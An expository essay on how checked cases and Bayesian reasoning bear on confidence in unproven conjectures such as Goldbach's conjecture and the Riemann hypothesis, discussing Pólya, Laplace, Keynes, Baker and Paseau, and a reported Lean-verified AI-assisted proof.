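# Numerical evidence and rational confidence in unproven mathematical conjectures

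## What it means to check a conjecture without proving it

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, a prime being a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. The Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach put a version of it to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 7 June 1742, and by early December 2026 nobody had proved or refuted it. Anyone can test it, though, with pencil and paper:

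4 = 2 + 2
6 = 3 + 3
8 = 3 + 5
10 = 3 + 7 = 5 + 5
12 = 5 + 7
14 = 3 + 11 = 7 + 7

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, gives the example 1984 = 1979 + 5. Checking an even number n is mechanical: one runs through the primes p up to n/2 and stops as soon as n − p is also prime. Sometimes this takes several tries. For 98, every prime up to 17 fails (98 − 7 = 91 = 7 × 13, for instance), but 19 works because 79 is prime.

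Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception, as A. C. Paseau reports in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (2023). How much should this raise our confidence that none exists? The same question arises for many other open problems in number theory that have the same form.

### One failure against any number of successes

A universal claim is a statement that every member of an infinite collection has some property. An instance is a single case that one can check by itself, such as "98 is the sum of two primes" for Goldbach's conjecture. A counterexample is an instance that fails.

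One counterexample refutes a universal claim, however many other cases have been verified. The conjecture would be false if somebody found an even number n for which n − p is composite for every prime p up to n/2. A search that finds no counterexample up to N does not prove the conjecture, however large N is, because infinitely many even numbers remain unchecked. Euler's formula n² + n + 41 shows how a pattern can fail after many successes. It gives a prime for all forty values of n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

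A proof covers all the cases at once, without checking each one. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because the numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even for any integers a and b. Nobody has found an argument that covers every case of Goldbach's conjecture.

Inferring that a conjecture holds in all cases because it holds in the cases examined is enumerative induction, which Paseau defines as inference from particular instances to a generalization. Paseau distinguishes this from "proof by mathematical induction", which is a real proof despite its name. It shows that 0 has a property and that whenever n has it, n + 1 has it too.

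Some famous conjectures do not break up into instances in this way. Most mathematicians believe that π is a normal number, meaning that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. No finite stretch of digits could refute this, however lopsided, because the frequencies might even out later. Gowers points out that nobody can even rule out that every digit of π is a 0 or a 1 from some point onward.

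### Confidence short of proof

A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that a statement is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is no leaning either way. It belongs to a particular reasoner at a particular time, before they can settle the matter. Mathematicians usually say "probably" or "almost certainly" rather than give a number, though Gowers thinks they might, if pressed, name the odds at which they would bet. Someone who is only just willing to risk £9 to win £1 on Goldbach's conjecture being true has a credence of 0.9 in it.

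Mathematicians' confidence varies considerably from one conjecture to another. In 2023, Gowers described them as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and the normality of π, and "quietly confident" of the Riemann hypothesis. He said they also thought there was probably no fast method for factoring large numbers, but would not be too surprised if someone found one.

Logic, not chance, determines whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so it is unclear what a credence of 0.9 in it could measure. Theories of probability for mathematics try to explain this.

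Mathematicians keep making such judgements because their work depends on them. Gowers points out that hard problems take so much time that one has to choose which statements are worth the effort. Similar choices arise within a single problem. Someone trying to show that P implies Q will often look for an intermediate statement R, such that P implies R and R implies Q, and must decide which candidate to try first and when to abandon it. A researcher with poor judgement about what is likely to be true will search badly, though a wrong guess can still be useful. Early in his career, Gowers spent a long time on a statement about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space) to which another mathematician later found a counterexample, but he solved other problems with some of the ideas from the failed attempt.

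### Primes and logarithms

Much of the evidence on conjectures about primes depends on how common primes are, which mathematicians describe using logarithms. The logarithm of x, written log x here, is the power to which one must raise e ≈ 2.718 to get x. Multiplying x by ten adds only about 2.3 to log x.

In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/log x, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as x grows. There are 25 primes up to 100, where the formula gives 21.7. Up to a million there are 78,498, and the formula gives 72,382, about 8 per cent too few. A better estimate comes from the fact that roughly one in every log t whole numbers near t is prime. Integrating 1/log t up to x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), which is about 78,628 for a million, only 130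 too many.

A person can be uncertain about a mathematical statement whose truth is already fixed. Suppose somebody has to bet on whether 1,000,003 is prime and has no time to do any division. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, by the prime number theorem. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and its digits show that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4, to about 0.27. If the bettor then tries all 168 primes below 1,000, none of them divides 1,000,003, so it is prime, and the bettor's credence rises to 1 even though the number itself has not changed.

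Some effects among the primes depend on log log x or log log log x, which grow so slowly that they barely change over any range a computer can search.

| x | log x | log log x | log log log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.9 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| 10¹⁸ | 41.4 | 3.72 | 1.31 |
| 10³¹⁶ | 727.6 | 6.59 | 1.89 |

The middle row is about as far as the Goldbach search has gone. The last row is near a point where the count of primes is known to overtake li(x), far beyond any direct count. From the first row to the second, x grows by a factor of a million billion, but log log x less than doubles. If a pattern changed only when log log x reached 10, the change would first appear at a number with more than 9,500 digits.

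### The zeta zeros and the Riemann hypothesis

The prime number theorem leaves open how far the true count of primes can stray from the estimate. That is the business of the Riemann hypothesis, and stating it takes one more function. For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Primes do not appear in this sum, but Euler found that the same number is a product with one factor for each prime:

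ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The reason is that any whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, as Dunn (2026) explains with pictures in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The factor for 2, written as a series, is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Their product contains the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each n that has no prime factors besides 2 and 3, and multiplying the factors for all the primes gives the full sum.

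Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), which are called the "trivial" zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many points off the real line. The first three above the line are 1/2 + 14.135i, 1/2 + 21.022i and 1/2 + 25.011i (to three decimals), and each zero above the line has a mirror image below it. As the number theorist Enrico Bombieri states it, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. This is also a universal claim. Its instances are the nontrivial zeros, and a counterexample would be a nontrivial zero off the vertical line through 1/2.

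Each of these zeros affects the count of primes. Riemann found a formula for this count. In its simplest version, which gives each prime a weight of log p and also counts powers of primes, the formula is a smooth main term plus a sum of waves, one for each pair of mirror-image zeros. The height of a zero sets how fast its wave oscillates, and its real part β sets how fast the wave grows, which is like x^β. If every β is 1/2, all the waves grow like √x. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, at equal distances to its left and right, so a single exception would produce a wave that outgrows √x. With β = 3/4, errors at x = 10¹⁸ could be around 10¹³, whereas under the hypothesis they would be nearer 10⁹ or 10¹⁰.

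The Riemann hypothesis implies that for x above 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than (√x · log x)/(8π). When x is a million, this bound is about 550. The actual difference is 130, or 24 per cent of the bound, according to the figures in plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*

### What a computer checks when it checks a proof

The hypothesis is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of it, and of a generalization to related functions, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof came as 175,187 computer files totalling about 17 million lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge had released it in Lean, so a computer could check it even though no referee could read it in a reasonable time.

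Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can process them. Its large shared library, Mathlib, covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts its size at over two million lines. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. The kernel checks each step and accepts it only if the rules of the logic allow it.

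Lean checks an argument, which is finite even when the claim covers infinitely many cases. The Goldbach search is also called checking, but it tests individual cases and will never finish.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might state it in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, even though this counterexample makes it false and therefore impossible to prove.

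Someone therefore has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after the release, certifies all four. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and several separately written checkers checked the proof in case the official kernel had a bug. Rubinstein's own run also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the entire proof in about 76,000 lines.

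### Scoring a credence

Once a conjecture has been proved or disproved, one can assess earlier credences in it. Calibration is agreement between stated credences and outcomes. For example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 80 per cent credence turn out to be true. Judging whether someone is calibrated therefore requires a batch of settled conjectures rather than a single one.

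The logarithmic score applies to a single case and is the logarithm of the credence a person gave to what turned out to be true. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a mathematician who gave it a credence of 0.9 scores log 0.9, or about −0.11. One who gave it 0.5 scores −0.69, and one who gave it 0.1 scores −2.30. The best possible score is zero. A person who gave a true statement a credence of 0 scores minus infinity, which is a reason to use credences of exactly 0 or 1 sparingly.

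The score also gives people a reason to report their real credence. Someone whose credence is p but who reports q has an expected score of p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. With a credence of 0.8, the expected score is −0.50 for reporting 0.8 and −0.93 for reporting 0.99.

It is easier to be well calibrated than to be accurate. Suppose someone assigns a 0.27 probability of being prime to every number near a million that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. They will be well calibrated, with an average logarithmic score of about −0.58. Someone who tests each number by division will also be well calibrated, but will score 0 every time, which is the maximum.

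## How checked cases change a probability

Suppose a computer checks every case of a universal claim up to N and finds no counterexample. Someone who gave the claim a credence p beforehand (the prior) can then calculate a new credence (the posterior) using Bayes' rule, an elementary theorem of probability.

A search can come out clean in two ways. Either the claim is true, and then a clean search was certain, or it is false and its first counterexample lies beyond N. Write S(N), the late-failure probability, for the chance that a false claim has no counterexample up to N. Before the search, the chance of "true" was p and the chance of "false, but clean up to N" was (1 − p) × S(N). A clean search rules out everything else, so the posterior is the part of what remains in which the claim is true:

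posterior = p / (p + (1 − p)·S(N))

Gowers derives the same formula for any consequence B of a conjecture A. In his version, the probability that B would hold even if A were false replaces S(N).

If half of a thousand conjectures are true, and one in ten of the false ones has its first counterexample beyond N, a search up to N refutes 450 conjectures and leaves 50 false ones among 500 true ones. A conjecture that survives the search is then true with probability 500/550, or about 0.91. A clean search multiplies the odds that a conjecture is true by 1/S(N), where S(N) is the fraction of false conjectures with no counterexample up to N. Here, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1.

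The number of cases checked does not appear in the formula and affects the probability only by lowering S(N). How much it lowers S(N) depends on how the claim would fail if it were false.

### Three ways for a claim to be false

Let p = 1/2 and N = 4 × 10¹⁸, which is about how far the Goldbach search has reached. Computers have therefore checked about two billion billion even numbers.

Suppose that a false claim fails at random in one case in a million, with each case independent of the others. The chance S of its passing the whole search is then 0.999999 raised to the power 2 × 10¹⁸, which has about 870 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The posterior is therefore practically 1. Nearly all of the checking was unnecessary, because three million cases would already have lowered S to 0.05 and raised the posterior to 0.95.

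Counterexamples need not turn up at a constant rate. Suppose instead that S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N, where log₁₀ N is roughly the number of digits in N. Then a tenth of false claims survive a search up to 10¹⁰, and a hundredth survive one up to 10¹⁰⁰. At 4 × 10¹⁸ the posterior is about 0.95, so checking two billion billion cases now raises the probability about as much as checking three million did at a constant rate.

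With an iterated logarithm, the search raises the probability even less. If S(N) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ log₁₀ N), half of all false claims have no counterexample up to ten billion, and a third have none up to 10¹⁰⁰. The same search then gives a posterior of about 0.69.

| If the claim is false | S(4 × 10¹⁸) | Posterior at 4 × 10¹⁸ | Posterior at 4 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| it fails at one case in a million | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 1 |
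| S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N | 0.054 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| S(N) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ log₁₀ N) | 0.441 | 0.694 | 0.700 |

The last column, for a search a thousand times as long, hardly differs from the one before, because a false claim that had survived to 4 × 10¹⁸ would probably survive the extension too. Its chance of failing there is 14 per cent if S(N) is 1/log₁₀ N, and under 3 per cent with the iterated logarithm. Reaching a posterior of 0.99 with S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N would require a search up to 10⁹⁹. Reaching even 0.95 with the iterated logarithm would require a search up to a number with a billion billion digits.

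In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) showed that repeated successes push a generalisation towards certainty under two conditions. Its prior must exceed zero by some definite amount, and if it is false, the chance that the next case fails must always stay above some fixed positive amount. A constant failure rate of one in a million meets the second condition. The two logarithmic assumptions do not, because the chance of failure at the next case keeps shrinking. With S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N, that chance is about one in 10²⁰ by the end of the Goldbach search. The posterior still tends to 1, since a false universal claim has its first counterexample at some finite number and S(N) must eventually fall to 0. But getting close to 1 may require checking more cases than anyone can compute. Which assumption suits claims about whole numbers depends largely on size bias, the fact that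 every number we can check lies near the start of the number line.

### Laplace's rule and the prior of zero

None of this works unless the prior is above zero, and one well-known way of expressing ignorance makes it exactly zero. Imagine drawing balls from a bag that holds white and black balls in unknown proportion, and putting each one back. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion of white, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. The chance of m white balls in a row is then the average of rᵐ over all proportions r, which is 1/(m + 1). Dividing the chance of m + n white balls by the chance of m gives the chance that, after m white balls, the next n are white as well:

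(m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The rule of succession estimates the chance of future successes from past results. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, it counts each even number that is the sum of two primes as a success. After two billion billion successes, the next even number is practically certain to succeed, but the chance that the next two billion billion all succeed is only a half. For a stretch a hundred times as long, the chance is about 1 in 101, and it goes to 0 as the stretch grows without limit. So, as Corfield (2001) points out in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, no amount of verification modelled in this way could raise one's belief in the conjecture above zero.

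The trouble comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which was meant to express an open mind. He spread the probability evenly over infinitely many proportions, so the single value "exactly 1" got none of it. If p is 0 in the formula for the posterior, the posterior is also 0, whatever S(N) is. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, calls such a prior "dogmatic" and says that "no amount of evidence will dig one out of that hole".

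The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same result in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where a universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe however many instances support it. He later described a family of inductive methods. For balls of two colours, these methods give a probability of (n + λ/2)/(n + λ) that the next ball is white after n white ones, where a larger λ means slower learning from experience. Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2, and for every positive λ an endless run of white balls still has probability zero. Carnap accepted this, arguing that an engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the next bridge, not for every bridge in an infinite universe. His argument is little help to a number theorist who wants to know whether a conjecture holds for all the even numbers.

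In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already rejected the assumption behind the result. Scientists come to trust general laws, so they must give those laws some probability to begin with, and Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed a positive prior for every sufficiently simple law. Infinitely many laws can have positive priors if the priors shrink fast enough. For example, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

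A small change of this kind to Laplace's bag has a large effect. If "every ball is white" gets probability 1/2 and the other half is spread evenly over the proportions, the late-failure probability after m draws is 1/(m + 1) and the posterior is (m + 1)/(m + 2). The posterior is 0.91 after nine white balls and within a billionth of a billionth of 1 after two billion billion. It rises this fast because the model treats every draw alike, so a counterexample is as likely early in the search as late. That is the assumption in doubt when numbers are checked in order of size.

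In the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka repaired Carnap's system along similar lines. He gave a positive probability to each hypothesis about which kinds of thing exist (only white balls, only black ones, or both), then applied a rule like Carnap's within each hypothesis. As more white balls are drawn and no black ones appear, the probability that all the balls are white tends to 1.

Under all three replies, universal claims may have a positive prior, but none of the replies determines how large it should be for a particular claim. Keynes criticised the Victorian logician W. S. Jevons for supposing that any unexamined hypothesis has probability 1/2. Three conjectures that exclude one another cannot each have that probability, so the worked example uses p = 1/2 only for convenience. Keynes thought that the prior usually comes from analogy with what we already know, and he illustrated the need for a prior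 with Pierre de Fermat's belief that 2^(2ᵃ) + 1 is always prime. It is prime for a = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, but a = 5 gives 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417. Keynes held that the four successes could lend the formula some support only if it had some probability on other grounds. One could also use the record of earlier conjectures as a guide to p.

### Pólya's rules

The mathematician George Pólya thought we could say much about such reasoning without numbers. His *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) lists patterns of inference he had noticed in his own work and in Euler's. The basic one, which he called the fundamental inductive pattern, is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible.

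This follows from the formula as long as p is neither 0 nor 1 and B might have failed if A were false. If B would have held anyway, S(N) is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau illustrate this with a railway timetable in *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* on Bayesian Spectacles. Trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, but if they do so every day, seeing them run is no evidence that today is Monday. Wagenmakers and Gronau tried some mathematical conjectures and found no consequence that was irrelevant in this way.

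*Is it plausible?* (Mazur, 2012) describes a test of the Riemann hypothesis that would succeed even if the hypothesis were false. The test is to pick points at random off the vertical line through 1/2 and confirm that the zeta function is not zero there. Because the zeros are isolated points, a random choice has no chance of hitting one. Finding a nontrivial zero and checking that it lies exactly on the line is a far more demanding test of the same hypothesis.

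Under two more of Pólya's rules, verifying a consequence B makes A very much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, and only a little more credible if B was quite probable. Gowers derives both rules from the formula. With p = 1/2, verifying a consequence that had a 1 per cent chance of holding if A were false raises the posterior to 0.99, whereas verifying one that had a 99 per cent chance raises it only to 0.503. His example is the discovery that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. This may impress a beginner who thinks large primes are rare, but someone who knows the prime number theorem expects there to be plenty to choose from, and so learns almost nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

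Precise predictions are strong evidence for the same reason, since they have more ways to fail. The most striking case in Corfield connects the j-function, which came from work on elliptic curves, with the monster group, an enormous algebraic object from a quite different part of mathematics. The j-function has an infinite series with the coefficients 196,884, then 21,493,760, then 864,299,970. The dimensions of the monster group's representations begin 1, 196,883, 21,296,876, 842,609,326. The mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884 is 196,883 + 1. Colleagues told him he was talking nonsense. This was reasonable, because the prior probability of any link between the two subjects was tiny and one near match was not enough to overcome it. But the next coefficient is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and the one after that is a sum of six numbers from the list, with repeats allowed. There are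 only 209 sums of up to six of those four dimensions, so a number picked at random up to 864,299,970 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of equaling one of them. Three or four such sums made a connection nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later proved it.

A verified consequence can also be a general theorem. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3 (for n positive) is a square plus twice a prime, as in 11 = 1 + 2 × 5 and 27 = 1 + 2 × 13. Mazur recounts that Euler was interested in the conjecture because it implies that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), which Euler believed but could not prove. Gauss proved this in 1796. His theorem counts in favour of Euler's conjecture, which is still open, but how much depends on how likely one thinks the theorem would have been if the conjecture were false.

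Pólya also held that a new consequence counts for more if it is very different from those already verified. In the formula, its weight depends on the chance that a false claim that passed all the earlier tests would pass the new one too. That chance is almost 1 for the next even number in a long search, but it may be much lower for a different kind of test.

*Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, by Franklin, quotes Pólya's rule that confidence "can only diminish when a possible ground for the conjecture is exploded". For example, suppose that H implies A, and that A has probability 0.8 and H has probability 0.5. Learning that H is false lowers the probability of A to (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Pólya's rule of analogy, that the truth of B makes a similar statement A more credible, does not follow from the formula alone. It also needs the assumption that some more general statement might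 imply both, so that the truth of B makes the general statement more probable, which in turn makes A more probable.

These rules hold only if B is all that one has learned. In Corfield's example, learning that an unknown number is even should make it more likely to be divisible by 4, since all multiples of 4 are even. But if one learns this by finding out that the number is either 2 or 6, it cannot be divisible by 4. Similarly, a mathematician may prove a special case and find that the proof does not extend to the general statement. Mazur notes that the point where the proof fails may hint that the general statement is false, in which case the special case is no encouragement.

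### Numbers, or only directions?

Pólya thought that evidence moves everyone's credence in the same direction, but that the size of the change could differ between experts. One of his reasons for distrusting numbers was a mistake. Astronomers had used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict the position of an unknown planet, and they found Neptune there. Pólya put the chance of a planet lying within a degree of the predicted spot at about 1 in 13,100. Since Bayes' rule divides the prior by the probability of the evidence, he concluded that the prior for Newton's theory must have been below 1 in 13,100, or the posterior would exceed 1. Such a low prior was absurd for so well tested a theory. According to Corfield, the physicist Edwin Jaynes found the error. Anyone who already trusted Newton's theory also expected the planet to be there, so the probability of finding it was high. The figure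 of 1 in 13,100 should instead be the value of S(N), the chance of finding the planet there if the theory is false and the planet's position is arbitrary.

Pólya calculated how a checked case changes the probability of only one mathematical conjecture, Euler's formula. For solids with flat faces, the formula is that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. The icosahedron, with 12 vertices, 30 edges and 20 faces, fits. Pólya estimated that about one in 60 triples of numbers up to 30 would fit by chance, so he multiplied the conjecture's probability by 60. That would turn a prior of 0.1 into 6, which is impossible for a probability. One should multiply the odds instead, so that odds of 1 to 9 become 60 to 9, a probability of 0.87. Corfield adds that even 60 is too high, because a solid always has at least one and a half times as many edges as vertices, and at least one and a half times as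 many edges as faces. If one counts only triples that meet these conditions and have at least four vertices and four faces, about 1 in 23 fits, and the posterior drops to 0.72.

Franklin's objective Bayesian view has something in common with both Pólya's and Jaynes's. He holds that how far evidence supports a conclusion is a matter of logic, like the relation of axioms to theorems but weaker. A mathematician's confidence in a conjecture can therefore be right or wrong, just as a jury that convicts is right or wrong about whether the evidence met the standard of proof. This is true even without an exact number, because some conclusions are plainly very likely on the evidence and others plainly are not. Franklin regards the qualitative rules as far more useful in practice than the numerical theorem. Subjective Bayesians, who allow any priors that respect the axioms of probability, accept the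 same rules, because the rules hold for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Franklin adds that some choices of p and S(N) are mistaken even when they are consistent.

### If the inputs are guesses

Nobody can measure p or S(N) for Goldbach's conjecture. Gowers calls this sort of reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because its inputs are verbal judgements rather than exact numbers. The table below shows how the posterior changes with different guesses for p and S(N). Each pair of figures gives the posterior after a search to 4 × 10¹⁸ and then after a search to 4 × 10²¹.

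| Prior | S(N) = 1/log₁₀ N | S(N) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ log₁₀ N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.158, then 0.179 | 0.022, then 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.674, then 0.706 | 0.201, then 0.206 |
| 0.5 | 0.949, then 0.956 | 0.694, then 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 0.994, then 0.995 | 0.953, then 0.955 |

The posteriors range from 0.02 to 0.99, so no single one deserves much weight. But for any prior, including values not in the table, checking a thousand times as many cases raises the posterior by at most 3.7 percentage points if S(N) is 1/log₁₀ N, and by at most 0.7 with the iterated logarithm. If late counterexamples are at all common, checking more cases on a faster computer will not settle whether the conjecture is true.

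Assuming a constant failure rate gives an equally robust result in the opposite direction. Even if the rate were one in 10¹⁶ instead of one in a million, and the conjecture's prior probability were one in a billion, the Goldbach search would leave practically no doubt. One has to decide whether there is a constant rate at all, but its size hardly matters.

The formula can also be used to work out what someone must believe about the search, given their starting and final probabilities. Someone who starts at 1/2 and reports 0.99 on the strength of the search alone must believe that at most about one in a hundred false claims of this kind would have survived it. Other people can dispute that belief with examples. Two mathematicians who agree on S(N) must agree on the factor by which the search multiplies the odds, even if one of them began as a sceptic.

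A very large factor favors a hypothesis only over the alternatives used to calculate it. Franklin reports a calculation by Gronau and Wagenmakers in which the first 100 million digits of π were 1.86 × 10³⁰ times more likely if all ten digits are equally frequent than if they are not. Their alternative allows the digits to have different frequencies, but assumes those frequencies stay constant. If the alternative is instead that the digits are evenly distributed for the first billion places and unevenly distributed afterwards, the factor is 1, because both hypotheses make the first 100 million digits equally likely.

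## Whether small numbers are a fair sample

The value of a clean search depends on S(N), which depends on whether small numbers behave like the rest. The German logician Gottlob Frege doubted that they do. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he attacked John Stuart Mill's view that mathematics rests on inductive evidence. Frege argued that when we generalise about the physical world, we assume that whatever holds at one place and time will hold at any other under the same conditions. But a number's position among the others, he wrote, is "not a matter of indifference like position in space". *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hoek, 2021) quotes his remark, from the same passage, that each number has "its own unique peculiarities". For example, only even numbers divide into two equal parts, 3 and 6 are triangular, 4 and 9 are squares, and 8 is a cube.

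### Baker's case against checked instances

The philosopher Alan Baker turned this remark into a full argument in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007). He started from the fact that there are infinitely many numbers, so any sample covers a vanishingly small part of them. Large numbers also differ from small ones. There are 16 primes and three squares between 200 and 300. Among the hundred numbers after 10¹⁰ there are no squares, and by the prime number theorem we should expect only about four primes.

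Neither fact is a decisive objection by itself. Scientific laws also cover an open-ended range of cases, and a scientist who studies a varied population can take a varied sample. A number theorist cannot, because every number we can check is what Baker called "minute", meaning that people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but not exponents on exponents. Infinitely many numbers are larger, and a number's size affects its properties. Baker concluded that the sample is always biased, and that checked cases should not raise anyone's confidence in a universal claim. He also thought that, in general, they do not raise mathematicians' confidence.

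The bias supports only a weaker conclusion, that S(N) may fall very slowly. By Bayes' rule, a clean search leaves an open-minded person's credence unchanged only if S(N) is exactly 1, which would mean that false claims never fail within reach of a search. Many do, including the claim that Euler's formula n² + n + 41 always gives a prime.

Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman objected that samples in science have a similar bias. Every raven anyone has examined lived close to us in space and time, yet we draw conclusions about ravens elsewhere. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), answers that we have good reason to think size affects how numbers behave, but no such reason to think distance from us affects how physical objects behave. William D'Alessandro found a weakness in Baker's examples. Baker had offered only one pattern that might hold for every minute number and fail later,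 and it relied on Skewes' number. That number is an upper bound, which later work has lowered to about 10³¹⁶, well within the minute numbers.

Hoek grants that induction over a mixed domain is riskier, just as a generalisation about all mammals is riskier than one about all magpies, but denies that it is worthless. Digits of π taken from evenly spaced stretches along its whole length would be better evidence than the opening digits, but that does not make the opening digits bad evidence. Gowers adds that the objection from smallness matters only where there is reason to suspect that small cases are untypical, which varies from problem to problem. If the largest possible value of some simple quantity were n − 1 for graphs (networks of points and lines) with n points, for every n up to 10, he might find those ten cases very convincing, because anything more complicated would almost certainly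 have appeared by then.

### Three kinds of size scepticism

People may distrust samples of small numbers for different reasons. In *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, Paseau (2021) distinguishes three kinds of sceptic by comparison with a vaccine trial that enrols only children under ten. A c-sceptic (for "comparative") thinks older participants are always better, and so prefers larger numbers. An s-sceptic (for "small") thinks young children react differently from everyone else, so people in their thirties would serve as well as people in their forties. A u-sceptic (for "unrepresentative") distrusts any single age group and wants a mixture.

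Suppose "small" means below 10¹⁰⁰, and somebody checks ten billion numbers between 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰⁰. The s-sceptic has no objection to their size. The u-sceptic still objects that all the numbers come from one range. The c-sceptic prefers this sample to one from just above 10¹⁰⁰, but would rather have even larger numbers.

Paseau shows that c-scepticism, like Laplace's rule, gives a universal claim probability 0. Let pᵢ be the probability that the number i satisfies the claim, given that all the numbers before it do. The probability of the universal claim is then the product p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …. If larger numbers are always riskier, the pᵢ keep falling, so the product is 0 and stays 0 after any finite search. For the product to be positive, the pᵢ must approach 1, so any number that might be a counterexample is at greater risk than all but finitely many of the numbers after it.

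The same reasoning applies to blocks of numbers. Suppose the prior is 0.7 and checking the first block raises it only to 0.701. The first block then had a 0.14 per cent chance of containing a counterexample, and at most 248 later blocks can have a higher chance. Paseau infers that s-scepticism is hard to defend, because the first block is among those most likely to contain one, but that u-scepticism is consistent with the mathematics.

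In that example, though, the claim still has a 29.9 per cent chance of being false after the first block has passed. The later blocks together account for all of this risk, even though each accounts for only a little. An s-sceptic who fears that most of the risk lies in numbers too large to check can therefore accept Paseau's calculation. The sceptic can also accept his argument that evidence is "frontloaded". Confidence cannot rise above 1, so beyond some point all further cases together must add almost nothing. But that point may lie far beyond any computer's range, as it did when S(N) was 1/log₁₀ N.

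### Why small numbers may be harder to pass

By 2024 Baker had changed his mind. He still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now argues that the bias makes them better evidence. Suppose someone proposes a limit to human strength and tests it on a thousand professional athletes. Because the athletes are unusually strong, their failure to exceed the limit is better evidence for it than the failure of a thousand people picked at random.

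Baker compares the athletes with the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which he calls "tiny". His first reason for the comparison is that tiny numbers are more varied. Most properties mathematicians care about, such as being prime, square, perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) or a Fibonacci number, become rarer as numbers grow. Above 500² = 250,000 there are runs of a thousand consecutive numbers with no square, and at around 10¹⁵ there are runs of a thousand with no prime. If a large number breaks a rule because it has one of these properties, a tiny number with the same property will probably break it too.

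Tiny numbers also include most boundary cases, the smallest numbers with a given property, where general claims often fail. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number. Finally, unusual combinations of properties are more common among tiny numbers. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and 0, 1 and 144 are the only squares in the Fibonacci sequence.

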